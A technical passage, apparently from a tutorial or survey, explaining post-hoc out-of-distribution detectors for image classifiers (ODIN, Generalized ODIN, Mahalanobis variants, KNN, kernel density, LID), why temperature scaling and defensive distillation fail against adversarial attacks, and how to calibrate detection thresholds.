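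5. Accept the input if this score is above the threshold, and reject it otherwise. For an accepted input, use the label from the original image.

Step 3 is the FGSM attack in reverse. It makes the predicted class more probable, whether or not that class is correct, so it needs no label. Here ε is the size of the defender's change, and it is much smaller than the usual attack budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. In the experiments below, ε was often 0.0014 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a third of one level.

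ODIN's input perturbation helps if it raises the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. Moving each colour value by ε in the direction that increases S raises log S by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Suppose two images both score 0.80 at T = 1, and this sum is 50 for the first and 20 for the second. With ε = 0.0014, the first image's score rises to about 0.86 and the second's to about 0.82, so a threshold can now separate them.

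In the networks they tested, Liang and colleagues found that the sum tended to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images, even among images with the same score. There is no proof that this holds elsewhere. If ε is too large, the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

ODIN's temperature scaling and input perturbation interact. At T = 1, the gradient for a very confident prediction is close to zero, because a probability near 100% can hardly rise. At a high temperature, the gradient points towards a wider gap between the top logit and the mean, and it stays informative even for confident predictions. With two classes, the interaction disappears because the sign of the gradient is the same at every temperature, apart from rounding, so only ε affects the perturbation.

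ODIN costs more than the MSP, because it needs two runs of the classifier and one gradient computation per image.

### The first results and how much depends on tuning

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on two types of network, DenseNet and Wide ResNet. Several of their OOD sets came from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. They either cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch from each photograph or shrank the whole photograph to that size. These are some of their results for FPR at 95%:

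| Network | Training data | OOD images | MSP | ODIN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |

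The result in the first row made ODIN well known, and it is one of the most favourable. The same OOD images were much harder to reject with a Wide ResNet. Shrunk photographs were harder to reject than cropped ones, probably because a crop shows only a fragment of a scene and looks less like a CIFAR image. ODIN helped little or hardly at all on the near-OOD images in the last two rows.

Liang and colleagues also tuned ODIN on images from the same OOD datasets they tested it on, whereas a deployed detector would not have examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will face. For each dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and used them to choose T from ten values between 1 and 1000, and ε from 21 values between 0 and 0.004. They kept the pair with the lowest FPR at 95% and tested it on the remaining images.

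"Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks" argues that the choice of tuning images hardly matters, and tests this by tuning on one out-of-distribution dataset and testing on another. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate on cropped TinyImageNet was 4.3% with six of the seven tuning sets, including one of random noise. With the seventh, cropped scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, it was 6.6%.

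In that exception, the search on LSUN had chosen T = 1000 and ε = 0, which leaves the input unchanged. Temperature alone therefore accounts for most of the fall from 34.7% to 4.3%. On shrunk TinyImageNet, temperature alone lowered the FPR from 40.7% to 14.9%, and changing the input lowered it further to 7.5%. On the LSUN crops, changing the input with the settings that suited the other datasets raised the FPR from 8.1% to 13.8%.

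The best settings also varied with how similar the OOD images were to the training data. When Liang and colleagues trained three networks on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as OOD data, the best settings for all three were T = 1 and ε no higher than 0.0002, which make ODIN almost the same as the plain MSP. ODIN lowered the DenseNet's FPR only from 84.1% to 81.1%. An image of a red pepper, from one of the OOD classes, produced logits much like those of an apple, from one of the training classes, and a high temperature can't separate inputs whose logits follow the same pattern.

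### Tuning without OOD images

In *Generalized ODIN* (2020), Hsu, Shen and colleagues aim to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images without learning from OOD data. They argue that the range of possible OOD images is far too large for any sample to represent, so tuning on one sample can bias the detector towards it. They make two changes to ODIN, which a developer can adopt separately.

The simpler change is to choose ε from ID images only. The developer perturbs ID validation images using each of six values of ε and keeps the value that gives the highest total score. Hsu and colleagues combine this with a fixed temperature of 1000 when they run the original ODIN as a comparison. This version needs no retraining, but without OOD images the developer can't check whether the chosen ε raises their scores just as much. It relies on the pattern Liang and colleagues observed, that ID scores usually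 rise more.

The larger change replaces the fixed temperature with one that the network learns for each input. Each logit becomes a fraction:

z_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

Here h_i(x) measures how well the input matches class i, and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the features. Since g(x) divides all the logits, it acts as a temperature for that input. It doesn't affect which class scores highest, because it is positive and the same for every class.

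The idea comes from conditional probability. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each class assuming the input is in-distribution. This equals the probability that the input is in-distribution and belongs to that class, divided by the probability that it is in-distribution. For an unfamiliar image, these might be 0.09 and 0.1. Both are rightly low, but their ratio is 0.9, so the classifier appears confident. Hsu and colleagues hope that h_i will behave like the numerator and g like the denominator. The detector then scores an input by its highest h_i, or sometimes by g, without the division that produced the overconfidence.

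Training does not force the network to split its confidence this way, because the loss depends only on the ratio and, without OOD images, there is no direct evidence about either part. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the form of the fraction to encourage the split. They tried three versions of h_i: the usual weighted sum of features, the negative squared distance between the features and a learned point for each class, and the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned direction. They report clear improvements over ODIN and, in some cases, better results than detectors tuned on OOD images. But the developer must train the classifier with the new final layer, so this part of Generalized ODIN is not post-hoc.

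### Why temperature does not make a classifier robust

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, so the largest logit stays the largest. If the classifier labels an altered cat image "truck" at T = 1, it also does so at T = 1000. The same images therefore fool the classifier at every temperature, and the smallest change that makes it label a given cat image "truck" is also the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, even with a full matrix of weights, temperature scaling is the only way to rescale and shift the logits linearly that never changes a classifier's predictions.

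Temperature does change the *score*, so it could still affect whether a detector rejects the altered image. But an attack that pushes the logit for "truck" far above the others also produces a wide gap between the top logit and the mean, and ODIN gives images with a wide gap a higher in-distribution score. The measurements are in the later section on attacks aimed only at the classifier.

Training a network at a high temperature is another matter, because it changes the weights. It was the basis of *defensive distillation*, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The procedure has four steps:

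1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Record the probabilities that it gives to each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce these probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Use the second network at T = 1.

The recorded probabilities contain more information than plain labels. They might show, for example, that a handwritten 7 looks somewhat like a 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped training the second network on these probabilities would make it respond more smoothly to small changes in the input. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to each pixel. The defence appeared to work well, as their attack on handwritten digits succeeded less than 1% of the time at T = 100.

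A network trained at T = 100 can produce the same probabilities as one trained at T = 1 by making its logits about 100 times larger, and this is roughly what happens. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the summed size of the logits averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

When the temperature goes back to 1, these large logits make the gradient useless. Suppose the ordinary logits would be (4, 2, −1) and distillation turns them into (400, 200, −100). The runner-up's probability is then about exp(−200), which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and the top probability rounds to exactly 1. A small change to any pixel changes neither number, so the gradient is zero and gives an attack no direction to follow. Attacks that use the logits directly can fail too. The original attack on the digits gave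 equal weight to changes in every logit, including those far too low to affect the prediction, and larger logits made this flaw worse.

Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which brings (400, 200, −100) back to (4, 2, −1), and making two other small changes. On the distilled network, the new attack produced the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of images and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they note that they had designed it for the distilled one. For *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100 and measured how far a stronger attack had to move each image. Temperature and distance were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), by the defence's inventors, acknowledges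 that attackers could now evade it and proposes a modified version.

Researchers call this effect *gradient masking*: the adversarial examples are still there, but the gradient no longer leads to them. It can reappear whenever someone trains at one temperature and tests at another. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained ordinary networks at temperatures up to 100, without distillation, and attacked them at T = 1 with a budget of 8/255 in L∞. These are the accuracies of their ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

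| Training temperature | No attack | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The network trained at T = 100 has an accuracy of at most 37% under attack, since robustness has to be judged by the most successful attack. It appears almost immune if tested only with PGD, which was the stronger attack on the ordinary network but by far the weaker one at high training temperatures. If the images had become harder to alter, both attacks should have become less effective. It is more likely that PGD failed because the gradient of the softmax loss, which it follows, no longer led it reliably to adversarial examples.

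Xuan and colleagues give a similar explanation. In their high-temperature networks, an image's features lie about equally far from all the wrong classes, so an untargeted attack gets a weak gradient with no clear direction. A targeted attack has a clear direction, and they state that the robustness does not hold against such attacks. They also argue that their tests did not weaken the gradient, because the attacks used T = 1. But defensive distillation also used high-temperature training, and it failed against attacks at T = 1. Tests of such a network should divide its logits by the training temperature, run PGD again, and add a targeted attack.

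## Scoring an input by its distance in feature space

The MSP, the energy score and ODIN all start from the logits. Pearce and colleagues traced some of the softmax's failures to inputs whose features lie outside the training clusters but far from any class boundary. A detector can look for such inputs directly by measuring how far an input's features f(x) lie from those of the training images. The best-known detector of this kind, which Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much the features normally vary in each direction.

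Suppose a network has only two features, and the training images of one class have a mean of (0, 0). The first feature has a variance of 4, so it typically deviates from its mean by about 2. The second has a variance of 0.25, so it typically deviates by about 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but many training images deviate by 2 in the first feature and hardly any do in the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, which gives 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2).

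Real features are correlated, so the general formula uses their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair:

MD_c(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean of class c. The formula is equivalent to rotating the axes until the features are uncorrelated and then dividing by the variances, as in the example. Most papers call this squared quantity simply the Mahalanobis distance.

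### The basic detector

A developer fits the detector once, in steps 1 to 3, and then scores each new input in steps 4 to 6:

1. Run the trained classifier on the labelled training images and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class to get its mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class. Compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences, and invert it.
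4. Compute the new input's features and their distance MD_c(x) to every class mean.
5. Take the smallest distance and put a minus sign in front, so that familiar inputs score high: M(x) = −min MD_c(x).
6. Accept the input if M(x) ≥ τ.

The basic detector requires no OOD images or retraining, and its only tunable setting is the threshold. The classes share one covariance matrix because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate one for each class. For example, CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and if the network has 512 features, a covariance matrix computed from 500 images has no inverse.

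### The link to the softmax

Lee and colleagues justify the distance with a known link between Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and the softmax. They assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean μ_c, and that all classes share the covariance Σ. Below, f stands for f(x).

1. The log of class c's density at f is −½ MD_c(x) plus a constant. The constant is the same for all classes because they share Σ.
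2. Multiplying out the distance gives MD_c(x) = fᵀΣ⁻¹f − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c is its density times its share of the data, β_c, divided by the sum of these products over all classes. The term fᵀΣ⁻¹f is the same for every class, so it cancels.
4. This leaves a softmax with the logits μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log β_c. Each is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, exactly as in the last layer of an ordinary classifier.

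The cancellation in step 3 explains why the distance can catch inputs that the softmax misses. Suppose the two-feature example has a second, equally common class with mean (8, 0) and the same variances. The point (2, 0) is at a distance of 1 from the first class and 9 from the second. For the point (2, 3), the distances are 37 and 45. The softmax depends only on half the difference between the two distances, which is 4 for both points, so both get an MSP of 98.2%, but their Mahalanobis scores are −1 and −37.

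The argument does not work in reverse, because a softmax classifier can be accurate even if its features are not Gaussian. Lee and colleagues only say that the features "might" follow such a distribution. As evidence, they labelled test images by the nearest class mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with the softmax. That suggests the class means are well separated, but it is only weak evidence about the shape of the clusters. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied a standard statistical test to the features of each class, and the test rejected the Gaussian assumption.

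### Two additions, and what they need

The full method of Lee and colleagues adds a small change to the input, as ODIN does, and combines scores from several layers. It needs a set of class means and a covariance matrix for each layer. In a convolutional layer, where each feature is a whole grid of values, they first average the grid to a single number. The score is then computed as follows:

1. For each layer, find the class whose mean is nearest to the input.
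2. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels, and move every colour value by ε in the direction that makes the distance smaller.
3. Run the classifier on the changed image and record the layer's score M_ℓ.
4. Add up the scores of all the layers, each multiplied by a weight: α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + …

The weights come from logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to tell ID validation images from OOD ones. A layer that doesn't help to separate them gets a weight close to zero.

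Lee and colleagues measured what each addition contributes using a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. The middle column gives the share of house numbers rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images:

| Detector | OOD images rejected | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
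| with the input change | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| with several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| with both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The plain distance beats the MSP but is well behind ODIN. Either addition alone raises the share of house numbers detected above 91%, so the two largely catch the same images that the plain distance misses. Using both still lowers the share missed from 7.7% with the input change alone to 3.6%.

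The comparison is not quite even, though. The MSP and the plain distance have nothing to tune, while ODIN and the three extended versions were free to use SVHN images to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the OOD validation images with FGSM adversarial examples made from ID images, which any developer can generate. These are the shares of OOD images that the full method rejected on the same type of network:

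| Training data | OOD images | MSP | Full method, tuned on OOD images | Full method, tuned on FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |

They conclude that their method, tuned without OOD images, outperforms ODIN tuned with them. That holds for the two LSUN rows, but on SVHN the tuned ODIN rejected 86.6% and 62.7% of the images, more than the FGSM-tuned method did.

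Tuning on the wrong OOD images can do even more damage. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tuned the full method on one OOD dataset and tested it on another. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN scenes was 98.2% when they tuned on LSUN but 43.4%, worse than guessing, when they tuned on SVHN. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves out the combination of layers because its evaluation doesn't allow any method to tune on OOD images. Most later work uses only the features just before the logits, so the results for "Mahalanobis" in a recent paper are usually for the basic detector.

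### Why the distance works although its assumption is wrong

Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that real classes cannot share a covariance matrix. A logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the predicted class depends mostly on the feature vector's direction from the origin. Each class therefore spreads outwards along its own direction, and no single matrix can describe the spread of them all. They trained a digit classifier with only two features to make this visible, and the shared covariance fitted its classes badly.

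They argue that the detector still works because real networks have hundreds of features, most of which hardly matter for classification. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 vary most. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the top nine directions, the same as with all 512, and 20.5% accurate using only the other 503.

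Ordinary images barely vary in these other directions, whereas SVHN images vary more. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, so it magnifies even small deviations there, just as it gave (0, 2) a distance of 16. Kamoi and Kobayashi computed the distance from different sets of directions, again with SVHN as OOD data:

| Score | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis, all 512 directions | 93.9% |
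| Mahalanobis, top 9 directions | 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis, other 503 directions | 94.1% |
| Euclidean distance | 89.3% |
| Mahalanobis, one mean for all classes | 93.9% |

All of the detector's performance comes from directions that are nearly useless for classification. The last row shows the *marginal* distance, which ignores the class labels and fits one mean and one covariance matrix to the whole training set. It does as well as the original distance. The link with the softmax that motivated the detector therefore explains little of its success.

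The marginal distance and ODIN rely on different information, so Kamoi and Kobayashi combined them by adding ODIN's score to the logistic regression. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a detector tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on TinyImageNet was 90.3% for ODIN, 92.9% for the marginal distance and 98.8% for the two together. But with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and a detector again tuned on SVHN, adding ODIN lowered the marginal distance's AUROC on LSUN from 76.7% to 56.4%. The combination also depends on tuning images that resemble the inputs the detector will receive.

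FGSM adversarial examples showed the same extra variation in the directions that matter little for classification, which is one reason to hope the distance also detects attacks. The section after next covers how well it does so.

### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

House numbers are far-OOD for a CIFAR network. On near-OOD images, the low-variance directions hinder detection. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The OOD images lay farther out than the CIFAR-100 images in the 120 directions with the most variance, but the two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, below the 80.1% of the MSP.

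The remaining directions make detection worse because the distance sums over all directions, and each adds random variation. Ren and colleagues show this with artificial data that has 1,024 independent features. In the first feature, the two training classes have means of −1 and 1, the OOD inputs have means of −3 and 3, and the standard deviation is always 0.25. The other 1,023 features have the same distribution for every input.

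An OOD input at 3 is 2 away from the nearest class mean, which adds (2/0.25)² = 64 to its distance. The other features add about 1,023 to every input's distance, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs. A gap of 64 is too small relative to this variation to separate the groups cleanly, and the AUROC was only 83.1%, even though the first feature alone separates them almost perfectly.

Their remedy is the *relative Mahalanobis distance*:

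RMD_c(x) = MD_c(x) − MD_0(x)

MD_0 is the distance to the mean of the whole training set, using a covariance matrix that ignores the class labels. In the 1,023 shared features, the class means equal the overall mean and the variances are the same, so these features' contributions to the two distances cancel. In the first feature, the overall variance is 0.25² + 1² = 1.0625, because it includes the gap between the classes. For an input at 3, the relative distance is 64 − 9/1.0625, or about 55.5. For an input at 1, the mean of a training class, it is 0 − 1/1.0625, or about −0.9. With the noise from the shared features removed, the AUROC was 100%.

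On real data the gains were smaller and depended on the network. The table gives AUROCs for three image tests and one with DNA sequences, where the OOD inputs came from unfamiliar kinds of bacteria:

| Network | Training data and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
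| Convolutional network | known bacteria, other bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

On the Wide ResNets, the relative distance mostly catches up with the MSP. The vision transformer was pretrained on a much larger image collection, and after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, its plain distance did slightly better than the relative one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed most of the features that don't help distinguish classes. The relative distance was steadier during training. On the bacteria, the plain distance peaked at 66.2% early and then fell to 53.1%, even as the classifier became more accurate.

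The relative distance subtracts MD_0, the marginal distance. This removes noise on near-OOD inputs, but it can also remove the signal on far-OOD ones, since MD_0 by itself detected SVHN as well as the original detector did. A developer who expects both kinds of input should test the original and relative distances on each.

### Dividing out the length of the features

The basic detector's performance also varies widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested it with two accurate ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photographs checked to exclude the ImageNet classes. The FPR at 95% was 31.3% with one, a vision transformer, and 58.2% with the other, SwinV2-B.

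They traced the difference to the *norm* of the features, the length of the vector f(x). If the features of a class followed a Gaussian with hundreds of dimensions, their norms would be nearly the same, because high and low values in different dimensions would average out. This was roughly true of the vision transformer, but in SwinV2-B the norms varied widely, both within and between classes.

When feature vectors differ in length between classes, a shared covariance matrix fits few classes well. Classes with long vectors spread widely and inflate the matrix, so anything near the origin counts as close to the classes with short ones. In SwinV2-B, images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were in-distribution or OOD. Müller and Hein found that shortening the feature vectors of OOD images made the detector miss more of them, while lengthening the vectors made it catch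 more.

This can make a detector fail on images that should be easy to reject. A plain black image causes little activity in the network, so its feature vector is short and its distance small. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images, such as noise and single colours, and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10% of the images. The detector failed 10 tests with SwinV2-B and 14 with another network.

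Their fix, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its norm before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only a vector's direction affects the score. With this change, the detector passed all 17 tests on both networks, and the share of NINCO images it accepted with SwinV2-B fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Normalising discards the size of the features, which the maximum logit and the energy score keep. Weaker features help those two scores to recognise an OOD image, but they can make a distance score less reliable, because they shorten the image's feature vector and may bring it closer to the class means.

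Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets. The averages for FPR at 95% were:

| Score | As published | With normalised features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 52.7% | – |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 38.9% |

Normalising the features improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the exceptions were vision transformers whose feature norms were already well behaved, and the third was a ResNet-50, where the FPR rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. After normalisation, subtracting MD_0 made the average result worse. Normalising also spread the false alarms more evenly across classes. With SwinV2-B, the rejected ID images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after.

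The choice of network mattered even more than the normalisation. With normalised features, the FPR ranged from 17.7% for the best network to 52.5% for the worst. If a developer can choose the classifier, it makes sense to compare several with the same detector.

### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the classes by measuring the distance to individual training images. Their detector stores the normalised features of the training images and computes the Euclidean distance from each new input to every stored vector. The score is the negative of the k-th smallest distance, which is called the *k-nearest-neighbour* (KNN) distance.

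The k-th smallest distance is a rough measure of how densely the training images surround the input. If the tenth-nearest training image is close, at least ten training images are similar to the input. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

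Normalising the feature vectors is essential here. Without it, the FPR at 95% on one ImageNet network was 61 percentage points higher. ID images had longer feature vectors than OOD images on that network, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so the distances between ID images were often large.

These are some of their results for FPR at 95%, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

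| Training data | OOD images | MSP | Mahalanobis | KNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.7% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 62.5% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | average of five datasets | 57.7% | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet | close-up textures | 68.0% | 55.8% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet | Places365 | 74.0% | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet | average of four datasets | 67.0% | 87.4% | 54.7% |

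KNN had the best averages, but the Mahalanobis distance was far better on SVHN, and the MSP was better than either on ImageNet's scene photographs. KNN's average on ImageNet improved to 38.5% when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. This version requires retraining, so it is not post-hoc.

Müller and Hein found the opposite ranking. On their ResNet-50, the basic Mahalanobis detector had an average FPR of 49.5% and KNN had 67.8%. Their network was more accurate than the one in the other comparison (80.9% against 75.1%). The two comparisons also share only two OOD datasets, so neither shows which detector would do better on another network. Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR than KNN on all 44 of their classifiers. Some of KNN's advantage over the basic Mahalanobis detector may therefore come from normalising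 the features, which a developer can do with either detector.

### Kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality

Two other scores based on neighbours come from work on adversarial examples, and Lee and colleagues used both for comparison. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) scores an input by its *kernel density*, which is high when many training images have similar features:

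KD(x) = average of exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

The average runs over the training images x_i of the class the network predicts. A training image with identical features adds 1 to the sum, and a distant one adds almost nothing. The developer has to choose the width σ, which determines how quickly the contribution falls with distance.

*Local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If the training images lay evenly along a line, doubling the radius around a point would double the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet it would multiply them by 4 = 2², and in a solid by 8 = 2³. The exponent is the dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimate it from the distances r_1 to r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

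LID(x) = −1 / (average of log(r_i / r_k))

With neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the average of the logarithms is −0.69 and the LID is 1.4. With neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4, the average is −0.14 and the LID is 7.1. In the second case there is nothing close by, and then many neighbours at similar distances. (The supplement to Lee and colleagues' paper prints the formula without taking the reciprocal, which would reverse the ranking.)

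Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently, which pushes the image off the surface where ordinary images lie. Its neighbours may then belong to several clusters. In their constructed example, an ordinary point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their 50 neighbours, but the ordinary point has an LID of 1.5 and the adversarial one has an LID of 4.4.

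Their detector computes the LID at several layers and combines the values by logistic regression, which needs adversarial examples to train on. Attackers have since evaded kernel density detection by taking it into account. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found LID ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network.

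### What each detector stores and computes

All these detectors need access to training images, which someone who has downloaded a finished classifier may not have. They differ greatly in how much they keep afterwards. Take a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, trained on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, and store each number in four bytes:

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
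| Marginal Mahalanobis | one mean and one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix | 17 MB |
| Mahalanobis, with or without normalising | 1,000 class means and one matrix | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 1,001 means and two matrices | 42 MB |
| KNN, all training images | 1.28 million feature vectors | 10.5 GB |
| KNN, 1% of training images | 12,800 feature vectors | 105 MB |
| Kernel density | 1.28 million feature vectors | 10.5 GB |
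| LID, batch of 100 images | 100 feature vectors per layer | 0.8 MB for this layer |

It is usually sensible to run KNN with only 1% of the training images. Sun and colleagues drew a random 1%, reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, and got an average FPR of 54.3%, against 54.7% with all the images. Ma and colleagues likewise found that 100 images and 20 neighbours were enough for LID to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary ones.

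All the detectors in the table can take their features from the classifier's normal run, so the extra time goes into computing distances. In Sun and colleagues' test, an image took 7.0 milliseconds with the MSP, 7.0 with KNN on 1% of the training images, 10.3 with KNN on all of them and 35.8 with the Mahalanobis distance. A developer can probably shorten the Mahalanobis time. Computing the formula separately for each class means multiplying by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix 1,000 times. Multiplying the features and the class means by a square root of Σ⁻¹ gives the same result, because the Mahalanobis distance is then the squared Euclidean distance between them. The developer can multiply the class means in advance, so each new image takes one matrix multiplication.

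The full method of Lee and colleagues requires much more computation because it changes the input differently for each layer. With five layers, every image requires five gradient computations and five runs of the classifier in addition to the original run.

Σ also has no inverse if some features never vary or if there are too few training images, and if some features barely vary, rounding errors can dominate the result. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ prevents these problems. But the constant also reduces the weight of the low-variance directions, which the detector relies on for far-OOD inputs, so it should be no larger than necessary.

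## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector on ordinary data

Whichever score a developer picks, the detector also needs a threshold τ. Setting it takes only ID images. OOD images come in afterwards, to measure how good the detector is:

1. Set aside ID images that the classifier never trained on, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Fix every setting of the score, such as ODIN's T and ε or the number of neighbours in KNN.
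3. Score the calibration images and sort the scores. To reject 5% of ID inputs using 5,000 calibration images, put τ just above the 250th-lowest score.
4. Freeze the settings and τ.
5. Score the ID test images, and check that the detector rejects about 5% of these too.
6. Score OOD datasets that played no part in steps 1 to 4, and report the share that the detector catches in each.

Any later change to the network or the settings requires repeating step 3. Raising ODIN's temperature, for example, lowers the scores, so the old threshold would reject far too many inputs.

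The size of the calibration set limits how closely τ achieves the target rejection rate. With 5,000 images, the true rate will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of the 5% target, and with 500 images, within about 2 points. *TriScore* calibrates its detector on at most 5,000 ImageNet images. When it uses a fixed threshold, it also rejects the most unusual 5% of a held-out ID set.

The 5% rejection rate for ordinary inputs holds only while they resemble the calibration images. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the detector may start rejecting 15% of ordinary scans. The rejection rate is therefore worth logging, although a rise could come from either changed equipment or unfamiliar cases.

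### When the tuning images come from the test

Published results often don't meet the condition in step 6. For instance, Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset they tested it on.

The choice of tuning dataset made little difference for the DenseNet on most datasets, but it mattered more for the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On cropped LSUN scenes, the MSP accepted 35.0% of the OOD images. ODIN accepted 21.8% when tuned on other LSUN crops, but between 28.1% and 31.3% when tuned on any of the six other datasets. Roughly half or more of ODIN's advantage over the MSP here therefore depended on tuning it on the right kind of images.

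When Lee and colleagues tuned on FGSM adversarial examples instead of images from the test dataset, ODIN lost even more on SVHN than their own Mahalanobis method did. These are the shares of SVHN house numbers caught at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images:

| Network | Training data | MSP | ODIN, tuned on SVHN | ODIN, tuned on FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 40.2% | 86.2% | 70.5% |
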